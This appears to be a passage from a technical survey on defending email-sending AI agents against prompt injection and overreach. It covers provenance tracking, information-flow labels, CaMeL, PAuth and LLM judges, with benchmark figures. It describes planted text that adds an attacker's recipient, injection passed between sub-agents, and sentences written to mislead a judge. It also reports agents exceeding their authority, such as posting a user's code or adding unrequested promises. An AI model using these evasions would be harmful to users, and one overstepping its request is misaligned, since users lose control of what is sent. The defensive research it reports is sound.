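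PACT, the system built by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument of a tool a role, such as "target" for recipients or "content" for message text, and each role has a minimum level of trust. PACT also records the sources and trust level of every value. When the software combines two values, the result keeps all the sources of both and the lower trust level. These records must carry over from one step to the next. When Fan and colleagues turned this off, harmless tasks still worked, but security in their controlled tests fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could pass through another tool and lose the record of its origin. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value, and treats two or more as a sign that the value's origin may have been obscured in this way.

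Lineage also has to cover each field of a contact record, not just the record as a whole. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a contact lookup that returns a trusted name with an email address supplied by an outsider. Checking the whole record lets the address through, but checking each field blocks it. Maria's own contacts may hold such addresses if her mail program adds them from incoming messages, so the lineage of Omar's address should include who entered it. Each address in a recipient list also needs its own check. Ameur and colleagues found that an early version of IntentFlow compared the list as one string, so an attacker's address could pass if it was appended to a legitimate one.

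Even a perfect record of sources doesn't establish that Maria asked for a value, since Priya's address is in her contacts too. Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material, and a check on sources alone blocked none of them. In their main test of 200 attacks, the comparison with the user's request and a separate check on database queries accounted for most of the blocked attacks. Lineage accounted for at most 16, all involving attachments or dates. Lineage may matter more if the limits are wrong or incomplete, but the researchers didn't measure that.

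Sometimes the user allows the agent to take a recipient from an outside message, as when Maria says "send it to the address in Priya's last email". *ToolFence* (2026) uses a model to judge each call, and accepts a recipient if it comes from the request or from the source the user named for it. The gateway would then need the lineage to confirm that the address came from Priya's message and not from the one below it.

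### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control is an old technique from computer security. Software attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs use the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents at Microsoft in a system called FIDES. They use two labels:

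- The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted).
- The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

The code around each tool attaches labels when the tool returns data. Maria's instruction is labelled T (trusted), and the body of an incoming email is labelled U (untrusted). The code assumes that an email's only readers are its sender and recipients, though somebody may have shared it more widely.

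When a value z depends on x and y, its labels follow from theirs:

```
integrity(z) = T only if integrity(x) = T and integrity(y) = T
readers(z)   = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

Suppose the sub-agent writes a note using Northwind's message, which Maria and Northwind may read, and an earlier exchange between Maria and Omar, which only those two may read. Only Maria may read both, so she is the only permitted reader of the note. The software can't determine which parts of the input a model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of all the input.

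Two rules then apply at the send call. The trusted-action rule allows the call only if the agent chose it in a context free of untrusted data, and if every argument that needs to be trusted is. The permitted-flow rule allows it only if every recipient may read everything in the email:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

In their experiments, Costa and colleagues allowed an email to be sent if it passed either of two checks. The first required the email to satisfy the permitted-flow rule and contain no untrusted link. The second required the agent to have decided to send it in a trusted context. Maria's email fails the first check because Omar was not a reader of Northwind's message. It passes the second if the assistant's model has read only her instruction and other trusted data. A copy to billing@northwind-pay.example also fails the first check, and it fails the second if the model has read the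 planted text.

The first of two gaps that matter for Maria is that this version ignores the labels of the arguments, so a call chosen in a clean context could still take its recipient from a stranger's email. Her gateway should use the stricter rule that the design also supports, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. The integrity rule in *Flowsh*, a later Microsoft system (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), covers both the context and the relevant arguments.

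The other gap is that a trusted context permits any disclosure. If the note quoted Maria's bank statement, the quoted text would reach Omar along with the invoice. Requiring the email to satisfy both rules would prevent this, but it would also block the invoice, because Omar was never one of the invoice's permitted readers. A developer can fix this by treating Maria's instruction as permission to add Omar to the readers of that one file, and then requiring both rules.

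### CaMeL and FIDES

Labels alone soon stop an agent from doing anything. Once the assistant's model reads one message from a stranger, its context is labelled untrusted, and so is every call it makes afterwards. CaMeL and FIDES both address this with an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and a different one reads the untrusted text.

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

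1. A planning model reads the user's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data, and writes a short program in Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It holds the results of tool calls in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. If a step requires reading, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
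4. The interpreter tracks which values each result depends on. Before each tool call, it applies a security policy to the arguments and their history.

For Maria's request, the program might be:

```
messages = search_mail(sender=contact("Northwind").email)
invoice  = latest_invoice(messages)
address  = contact("Omar").email
note     = quarantined_model("Write a short covering note", invoice)
send_email(to=[address], cc=[], attachments=[invoice], body=note)
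```

The planning model finishes this program before any software opens Maria's mail, so the planted text can't add a recipient. The search also covers only Northwind's address, which keeps the stranger's message out of the later steps. If Northwind's invoice contained planted text, that text could distort the note but not change the note's recipient.

FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time. If a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a variable name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it loses permission for later actions. A developer can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, because one bit is too small to carry a planted instruction. The assistant could then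 check whether the search had returned an invoice without reading any of the messages.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The first four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
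| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and rules only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding data in variables let the agent do much of the work that labels alone had blocked, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68.0% of the travel tasks and 64.5% of the office tasks. The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real mail system has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

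Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was far more secure than defences that filter tools or rearrange the prompt, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models they tried, but it completed only 11.3% to 30.9% of the harmless tasks, against 20.6% to 60.8% with no defence. They were testing it as a rival to PACT and used fairly weak models, which matters because CaMeL depends heavily on how well the planning model writes programs.

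### When labels block too much

Many failures come from tasks whose next step depends on the data, such as "do what Priya asks in her last email", because no program written in advance can contain the right calls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen and also finds this dependence to be the main limit. It adds that many tasks only seem to have this dependence, since a planner can often anticipate the possible states of the screen and write a branch for each.

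PACT relaxes the rules for content but keeps them strict for targets. On the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of harmless tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Fan and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL and FIDES judging whole calls, which is only partly fair. FIDES can label each argument, and CaMeL's policies can examine arguments and their history, although the policies in published tests didn't always do so. PACT is weakest at working out the labels automatically. On 20 real tools, it identified a value's origin correctly 77.4% of the time and an argument's role 87.1% of the time.

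*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that is told about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. A user whose to-do list arrives by email can approve the list once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many human decisions across the completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8).

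Endorsement is risky for email. If Maria endorses a message after reading only its first paragraph, any instruction planted further down also becomes trusted. She should endorse only a single value extracted from the message, such as an address.

Labels must also last as long as the data. If the assistant saves the invoice on Monday and attaches it to an email in a new session on Friday, it has no record of where the file came from unless the label is stored with it. Flowsh, which controls what agents do through a computer's command line, keeps labels in the file system for this reason. Flowsh cut approvals per completed task on office-style work by a factor of 5.8 compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks.

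### When another agent writes the note

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, but Maria's assistant uses a sub-agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. They told a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as data and kept to their plans. The main agent then inserted the summary, which contained the planted text, into the request "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed it to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model followed the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

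The same thing could happen if Maria's assistant told the sub-agent, "Write a covering note for this message," and pasted the message underneath. If the sub-agent had permission to send email, it could then act on any text planted in the message.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for plain-language instructions that contain no outside data, and another for the data, which is held in variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. Because so few attacks succeeded against ordinary CaMeL, the benchmark probably contains few that exploit the gap, and an attacker who knew about the gap might succeed much more often.

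Two other criticisms concern what CaMeL can check. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time and have no natural way to express requirements on a whole run, such as requiring that an action eventually happen. Maria's limit of one email is another such requirement. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove anything about a plan before it runs.

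### PAuth: the call each service expects

In Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), a design by Sharma and colleagues that works without labels, each online service derives the call it expects from the user's task. The service also requires evidence that every value in the actual call came from the right calculation.

Their main example is the request "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". If Citi reports a balance of $400, the request justifies a payment of $100 to Citi. It doesn't justify $101, or $100 to anyone else. A longer version adds a condition, that the agent should pay only if the balance is over $1,000. It works as follows:

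1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent passes it to Citi and Chase. The signature prevents the agent from changing the wording.
2. A model at Chase translates the task into a short program. This model has no access to web pages or mail, so an attacker can't plant text for it to read. Nobody runs the program.
3. Ordinary code extracts from the program everything that affects Chase's own call. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice:

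```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns an envelope, which pairs the value with the expression that produced it, and signs the pair: ⟨1200, Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")⟩.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300. The amount and the recipient both match the slice, so Chase makes the payment.

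If planted text leads the agent to request $301, or to send $300 to John's account, the call doesn't match, and Chase asks the user whether to make that exact payment. The agent can do the division itself, but it can't forge a larger balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

PAuth scored perfectly on 100 harmless tasks and 634 adversarial calls in AuthBench, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built by extending AgentDojo. The adversarial calls change a value, use a tool that the task doesn't need or skip a condition. PAuth "blocked" them by asking the user. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model.

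The 100 accepted tasks had carefully worded descriptions. One original task was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone else's message. The rewritten version included her name, her email address and the two channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question and the other 29 prompted the user. Maria's sentence, which uses "latest" and "Omar", is closer to the original style. The researchers also made the adversarial calls by altering correct runs, so the test shows that PAuth compares calls with slices accurately, but provides little evidence about attacks on the translation or on the user.

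PAuth's guarantee rests on five assumptions:

- The interface is authentic, so the task the user reads is the one they sign.
- The connections between the parties are secure.
- Each service's model translates the task correctly.
- Each service tells the truth about its own data.
- The user reviews every task carefully, and the task is unambiguous.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error is usually harmless because a wrong rule would rarely match a wrong call, so the service would just ask an unnecessary question. That is convincing for random errors but less so for misunderstandings that two language models share. If the agent and the mail provider's model both take "latest" to mean the invoice that arrived last, the wrong invoice will match the wrong slice and the service won't ask Maria.

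Surapani and colleagues say their warning about models that write their own policies also applies to PAuth, but in PAuth the service's model writes the slice, not the agent's. The agent can still influence the task text when a value has to be looked up. In another of Sharma and colleagues' examples, the user wants a balance emailed to the third address in a contacts file. Gmail can't predict what a model will find in the file, so it puts a placeholder in the slice that no value can match, and it would ask the user about any address. To avoid the question, the agent may look up the address first, highlight it in the task and ask the user to sign the new wording. A hijacked agent could highlight the stranger's address instead, and the user would have to notice to stop it.

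### Applying both approaches to Maria's email

For PAuth to check Omar's address without a question, Maria's contacts would have to be a service that signs its answers. Her mail provider's slice could then be roughly:

```
let omar    = Contacts.lookup("Omar")
let invoice = latest(Mail.invoices("Northwind"))
Mail.send(to=omar.email, cc=none, attachment=invoice, body=LLM(invoice))
```

The last value is the placeholder for text that a model will write. The next table compares this slice with a label system that requires a trusted recipient and allows untrusted content.

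| What goes wrong | Labels | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies in billing@northwind-pay.example | Blocked, because the address is untrusted | Asks Maria, because the slice has no copied recipient |
| The assistant picks Priya from the contacts | Allowed, because her address is trusted | Asks Maria, because the lookup was for Omar |
| The assistant attaches last month's Northwind invoice | Allowed, because it has the same labels as the right one | Asks Maria, because it isn't the latest |
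| The note tells Omar to dispute the bill | Allowed as content | Asks Maria, as it would for any note |

PAuth is stricter than labels because it compares each value with an expected one, whereas labels only rule out sources. The gateway can already make some of these comparisons, since the limits derived from Maria's instruction contain Omar's exact address and the invoice's digest. If the software set those limits correctly, combining them with labels would block the first three errors without any change to her mail provider.

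### Text with no expected value

Neither approach can verify the covering note. PAuth has nothing to compare it with, so Maria would have to answer a question about every note her assistant wrote. She could avoid that by putting the exact words in the task, such as "Here is Northwind's latest invoice", or by agreeing to a fixed template.

A label system can let a summary through without checking whether its content is any good. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The empty summary still goes to the right person without breaking any rule. The policy could also require the text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise anything from outside.

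Software also can't reliably work out where the note came from afterwards by searching for copied text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compare the arguments of each call with protected values, including encoded forms of them, but acknowledge that paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces escape the comparison. The assistant's software therefore has to record what the sub-agent has read when it writes the note. That record can't prove which message influenced a sentence, but it can rule messages out. If the sub-agent received only the invoice, the stranger's message can't have shaped the note.

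### Outside text that decides what happens

Untrusted data can also affect an email without supplying any of its contents. Suppose Maria says, "If Northwind's invoice is overdue, tell Omar to pay it today." The recipient and wording could come from her, but a message in her inbox determines whether the email is sent, so a stranger can trigger it by faking a payment reminder.

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still determine which of the existing branches the program takes. Similarly, Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop forbidden data from flowing directly into a call, but they state that it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes. Preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer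 unlikely to carry an attack, which is reasonable if the danger is a hidden instruction, but a "yes" would be enough for the attacker in Maria's case.

PAuth includes conditions in the slice and requires a signed value for each one. This works for a bank balance because Citi is the authority on it. Maria's mail provider can sign a statement that a reminder is in her inbox, but it can't confirm that the reminder is true. For a condition like this, the software should accept data only from a source Maria would trust to settle the question, such as her accounting system, or else ask her.

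An auditor can look for this kind of influence afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines a completed run for both copied content and influence on the agent's decisions. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES-style labels. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Because NeuroTaint works offline, it could help explain a bad email but not prevent it from being sent.

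### What the services learn

CaMeL and FIDES run on the agent's side, so Maria's mail provider receives only the finished email. With PAuth, a service needs the task to work out which call to expect. Sharma and colleagues accept this drawback as unavoidable because the alternative is to rely on the agent's own account of what the user wanted.

They argue that a service otherwise learns only what it needs to check its own call, but that can still be a lot. In the Citi example, Chase would learn the payment amount in any case, but the envelope also contains the full balance of $1,200. In their implementation, a program between the agent and the services sends each task to every connected service, even those the task doesn't involve. If Maria had also connected a shopping site, it would receive her sentence about Northwind and her accountant. A developer should send the task only to the services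 that will take part.

For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, derives the expected calls itself and forwards only the calls it has authorised. Maria's gateway could be this proxy. Her mail provider would then never receive the task, but she would have to trust whoever runs the gateway with her instruction and her mail credentials.

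## Judging whether an email fits the request when rules do not settle it

An email can meet every limit that the software derived from Maria's instruction and still contain something she never asked for. For example, the sub-agent might write this covering note: "Hi Omar, here is Northwind's latest invoice. We're disputing the delivery charge with them. Please tell them we'll pay the rest early." The email has the right recipient and attachment, and the note is short and contains no links. But Maria didn't ask the assistant to mention the dispute or to promise early payment. Confidentiality labels could catch the mention of the dispute if the sub-agent took it from messages that Omar wasn't allowed to read. They wouldn't catch a promise that the sub-agent made up, because it reveals no confidential information.

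Because the gateway has no list of acceptable sentences, developers use a second language model to judge whether a proposed action fits the user's request. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions, explains that this judgment matters when policy permits an action that doesn't match what the user asked for, or denies by default an action that the user clearly requested. If there is too little context to decide, the system should suspend the action until it has more information.

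The judge may hold an email that passed the fixed limits, but it should never release one that failed them. If it could, an attacker who fooled the judge could also change the recipient.

### What the judge reads

The judge needs Maria's sentence from the intent record, the exact email the gateway would send, and a list of the tool calls that led to it. It can't do the job without her sentence. When *SudoBench* removed the authorisation details from its pairs of requests, the authorised and unauthorised versions looked identical, and models handled both correctly in only 5.8% of pairs.

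The history matters because steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to send email, but emailing an outside address right after reading the records could be a leak. In Maria's case, the list of calls might show that the sub-agent opened a thread about the dispute, which it didn't need for a covering note.

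Some material should stay out of the judge's input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for a coding agent that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its calls. An agent can write a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, which might mislead the judge. Planted text enters through tool results. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the judge did worse on a test of agents that had gone too far. When it removed the user's messages as well, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

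Without tool results, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. An email gateway can give the judge the identifier's source from its lineage records ("this address came from Maria's contacts") without showing any text from her inbox.

A judge built for testing agents may separate trusted from untrusted input differently. The judge prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that work with images, labels the agent's claims as untrusted and tool results as trusted. That suits a test in which researchers control the tools, but at Maria's gateway a tool result could be the stranger's message.

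The judge has to read the covering note, since that is the text it is assessing. Planted text could therefore lead the sub-agent to write a sentence aimed at the judge, such as "Maria has already approved this wording". The software should put the note in a separate field, labelled as material to assess. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the judge, like the sub-agent, is a language model.

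Anthropic found that any task delegated to a sub-agent looks fully authorised from inside the sub-agent, because the main agent's request appears where the user's message would be. Anthropic's judge therefore also checks each task when the main agent hands it over. Maria's judge should compare the email with her own sentence, never with the assistant's request to the sub-agent.

### What to ask it

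Asking whether an email would help Maria is too loose a test, since paying early might well help her. Anthropic uses a prompt to check whether the user authorised the action, not whether it relates to the user's goal. Under that prompt, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied strictly to email, that rule would exclude any covering note, because Maria didn't mention one. Her judge needs to decide whether each part of the note completes her request or enlarges it.

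| Sentence in the note | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is Northwind's latest invoice." | Nothing beyond naming the attachment | Fits |
| "We're disputing the delivery charge with them." | Information that Maria didn't ask the assistant to share | Hold |
| "Please tell them we'll pay the rest early." | A commitment, and a new task for Omar | Hold |

Going through the email sentence by sentence makes it harder to miss a promise that follows an ordinary opening. It also produces a reason that a person can check.

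The judge's answer has to be in a form the gateway can read. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked models to list the policy requirements, findings and evidence along with their decision. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave no usable decision for 117 to 124 of 160 inputs. Each failure blocked the action, so counting blocked actions alone would have made the model look careful. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every decision usable, though not always correct. If Maria's gateway can't read the answer, it should hold the email and log a failed review instead of a refusal.

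### Task Shield and LlamaFirewall

Early judges of this kind were built to catch planted commands. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Task Shield* to test whether each action serves the user's task instead of whether it looks harmful. A model first extracts every instruction from the conversation, including those in tool results and in the agent's own plans. It then scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks, and the software adds up the scores. If the total is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

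Jia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Under the most effective of three attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and the completion rate for user tasks rose from 50.08% to 69.79%.

The zero threshold works for planted commands, which usually have nothing to do with the task, but it is much too lenient for Maria's note. Sending the email clearly contributes to her request, and a model might give even the promise a small positive score because the promise concerns the same invoice.

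LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025, includes an alignment check that uses a model to compare the agent's behaviour with the user's stated goal. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the check covers the agent's full chain of reasoning; Anthropic's judge never receives that reasoning. The reasoning can reveal that an agent has changed its goal before it acts, but a hijacked agent can also use it to persuade the checking model that its actions are justified.

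*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the work, reports that the alignment check caught 83% of attacks in a private Meta dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. LlamaFirewall as a whole cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but a separate filter for malicious prompts contributed to that result. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called the alignment check "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*. These figures concern hijacked agents, so they are weak evidence of how well the check would catch an agent that adds a promise because it is trying to be helpful.

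### Accuracy in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents and business operations, not from email. It shows that judges can be very accurate when the authorisation is set out in writing. Jing and colleagues built 50 scenarios, each of which keeps an operation such as a refund fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. The refund might be valid while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone revokes the delegation. Two of the eight judges they tested got all 160 test cases right. Three others allowed six to 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused eight to 15 permitted ones. A model trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80, since a forbidden refund contains no such content.

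Judges do far worse when the request doesn't state its limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the judges built into three products on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
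| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three judges blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Stronger models didn't fix this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 when a stronger model from the same company judged the same actions. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

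However, the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool result contained the rule that put the action out of scope. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying whose, while the answer key allows deleting only the user's own. The high miss rates therefore reflect missing information at least as much as poor judgment.

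Anthropic reports that an early version of its judge missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents going too far and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by its employees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the judge blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. This is a strong result because human review is a realistic alternative, but the commands were clearly dangerous, and an unrequested promise in a polite email is harder to spot.

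Willison distrusts AI-based defences because the same input can produce different answers. Yang and colleagues found such variation in Claude Code's default judge, which missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds. An attacker who can make an agent retry may eventually get an approval, so the gateway should limit retries and apply any refusal to later versions of the same email.

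### How judges are misled

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its judge wrongly approved an action, the judge had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm. Maria's judge could make the same mistake by treating "email it to our accountant" as permission to discuss anything an accountant might need to know.

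A judgment about risk can also override one about authorisation. Codex's judge rates both. After Yang and colleagues added explicit rules to the requests, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the action to be reversible or limited. A sentence about a delivery charge would look harmless too. The judge should therefore decide only whether the request covers the sentence, and the gateway should apply any rule about risk separately.

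Deliberate attacks are harder still to measure. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen its judge. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, none of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the judge on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so the test provides little evidence of what the judge contributed.

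### How often agents exceed their authority

A judge's usefulness depends partly on how often agents exceed their instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). They collected 44 documented cases of agents doing so and expanded them into 286 tasks across ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare.

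Each task has what they call an authorization contract:

- The instruction is the user's request in ordinary language.
- The completion criteria state what counts as finishing the task.
- The out-of-authorisation actions are specific acts that go beyond the request.

In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. An agent that posts the user's code and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but exceeded its authority. The test environment makes it possible for the agent to post, because the aim is to find out whether it will refrain.

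The forbidden actions came from the documented cases. Models drafted the contracts and checked them against the sources, and two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then examined each run for the listed actions. A person labelled 100 of the runs without knowing the model's answers and agreed with it on 97.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three agent programs. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included a forbidden action. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so completing the task is no evidence that the agent followed its instructions.

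On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when the task contained malicious text (17.6%). A defence aimed only at prompt injection would miss many of these failures.

The researchers built every task around a known failure and added something to provoke it, so the 19.2% figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the actions listed in the contracts, so they may have missed others.

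### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms if unauthorised emails are rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 emails are unauthorised, a judge that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 10 unauthorised emails and 200 authorised ones.

```
correct alarms = 0.95 × 10    =   9.5
false alarms   = 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
all alarms                    = 209.3
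share correct  = 9.5 / 209.3  =   4.5%
```

The judge raises about 209 alarms, and fewer than 5% of them are correct. If Maria's assistant sends 20 emails a day, she would get an alarm roughly every two and a half days and a correct one about every 53 days. By the time a correct one arrives, she might well be dismissing alarms without reading them.

The next table changes the number of unauthorised emails or the judge's error rates. All the email counts are invented.

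| Judge | Unauthorised emails per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| Invented judge | 1,920 | 1,824 | 161.6 | 91.9% |
| LlamaFirewall's alignment check (83% caught, 2.5% wrongly flagged) | 10 | 8.3 | 249.8 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's early judge (83% caught, 0.4% wrongly flagged) | 10 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 17.2% |

With 1,920 unauthorised emails, the same share as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than nine in ten of the invented judge's alarms would be correct. A judge can therefore score very well on a benchmark full of violations and still bother users with too many false alarms in ordinary use. When violations are rare, cutting the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 0.4% raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching a few more violations would.

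Adding another judge may make this worse. Jing and colleagues tried a stricter model as a second reviewer on 1,215 access requests with known answers. It caught the only remaining request that the first reviewer had wrongly approved, but rejected another 171 valid ones. A better remedy is to give the judge fewer emails. If Maria accepts a fixed covering note for routine invoices, the gateway can check that the text matches exactly, without a judge.

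A false alarm also does less harm if the agent can fix the problem with a small change. When Anthropic's judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The system turns to the user after three consecutive refusals or 20 in a session. The sub-agent could delete the disputed sentences from Maria's note and submit the shorter version, so she wouldn't have to decide anything.

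### Whether intent can only be estimated

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no judge, however accurate, can verify what a user intended. A gateway must assess both whether an action obeys the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. The first question has a definite answer, which the system can confirm afterwards, for instance by checking that a payment stayed within its budget. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the second does not, because intent has no formal definition to check an action against. Nobody can observe the user's mind either, so feedback after the event is only a rough substitute, influenced by how things turned out.

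They conclude that an authorisation decision includes an estimate of intent and that calling it "verified" is misleading. Their main example is Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. They accept that its cryptography is sound, but object that the name suggests the problem of meaning has been solved. They want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score for intent that is openly uncertain.

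Informed people can agree on cases even when a concept has no formal definition. In a study by Jing and colleagues, three security experts working independently gave the same label to 186 of 200 cases. But those cases came with written policies and evidence, and ordinary instructions are looser. In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates. The AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer and the model judge agreed on what had been sent, but they interpreted "dates" differently, and only the human reviewer found that the additions exceeded the request.

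Maria's authorisation rests on what she said and the inferences she accepted, not on her thoughts, which nobody can observe. A judge has to interpret her words and may get them wrong, but they are on record, so other people can interpret them too.

The claim that intent can't be confirmed applies to feedback given after the email is sent, but not to a question asked beforehand. If Maria reads the finished note and accepts it, her acceptance itself authorises the note, rather than just being evidence of what she intended earlier.

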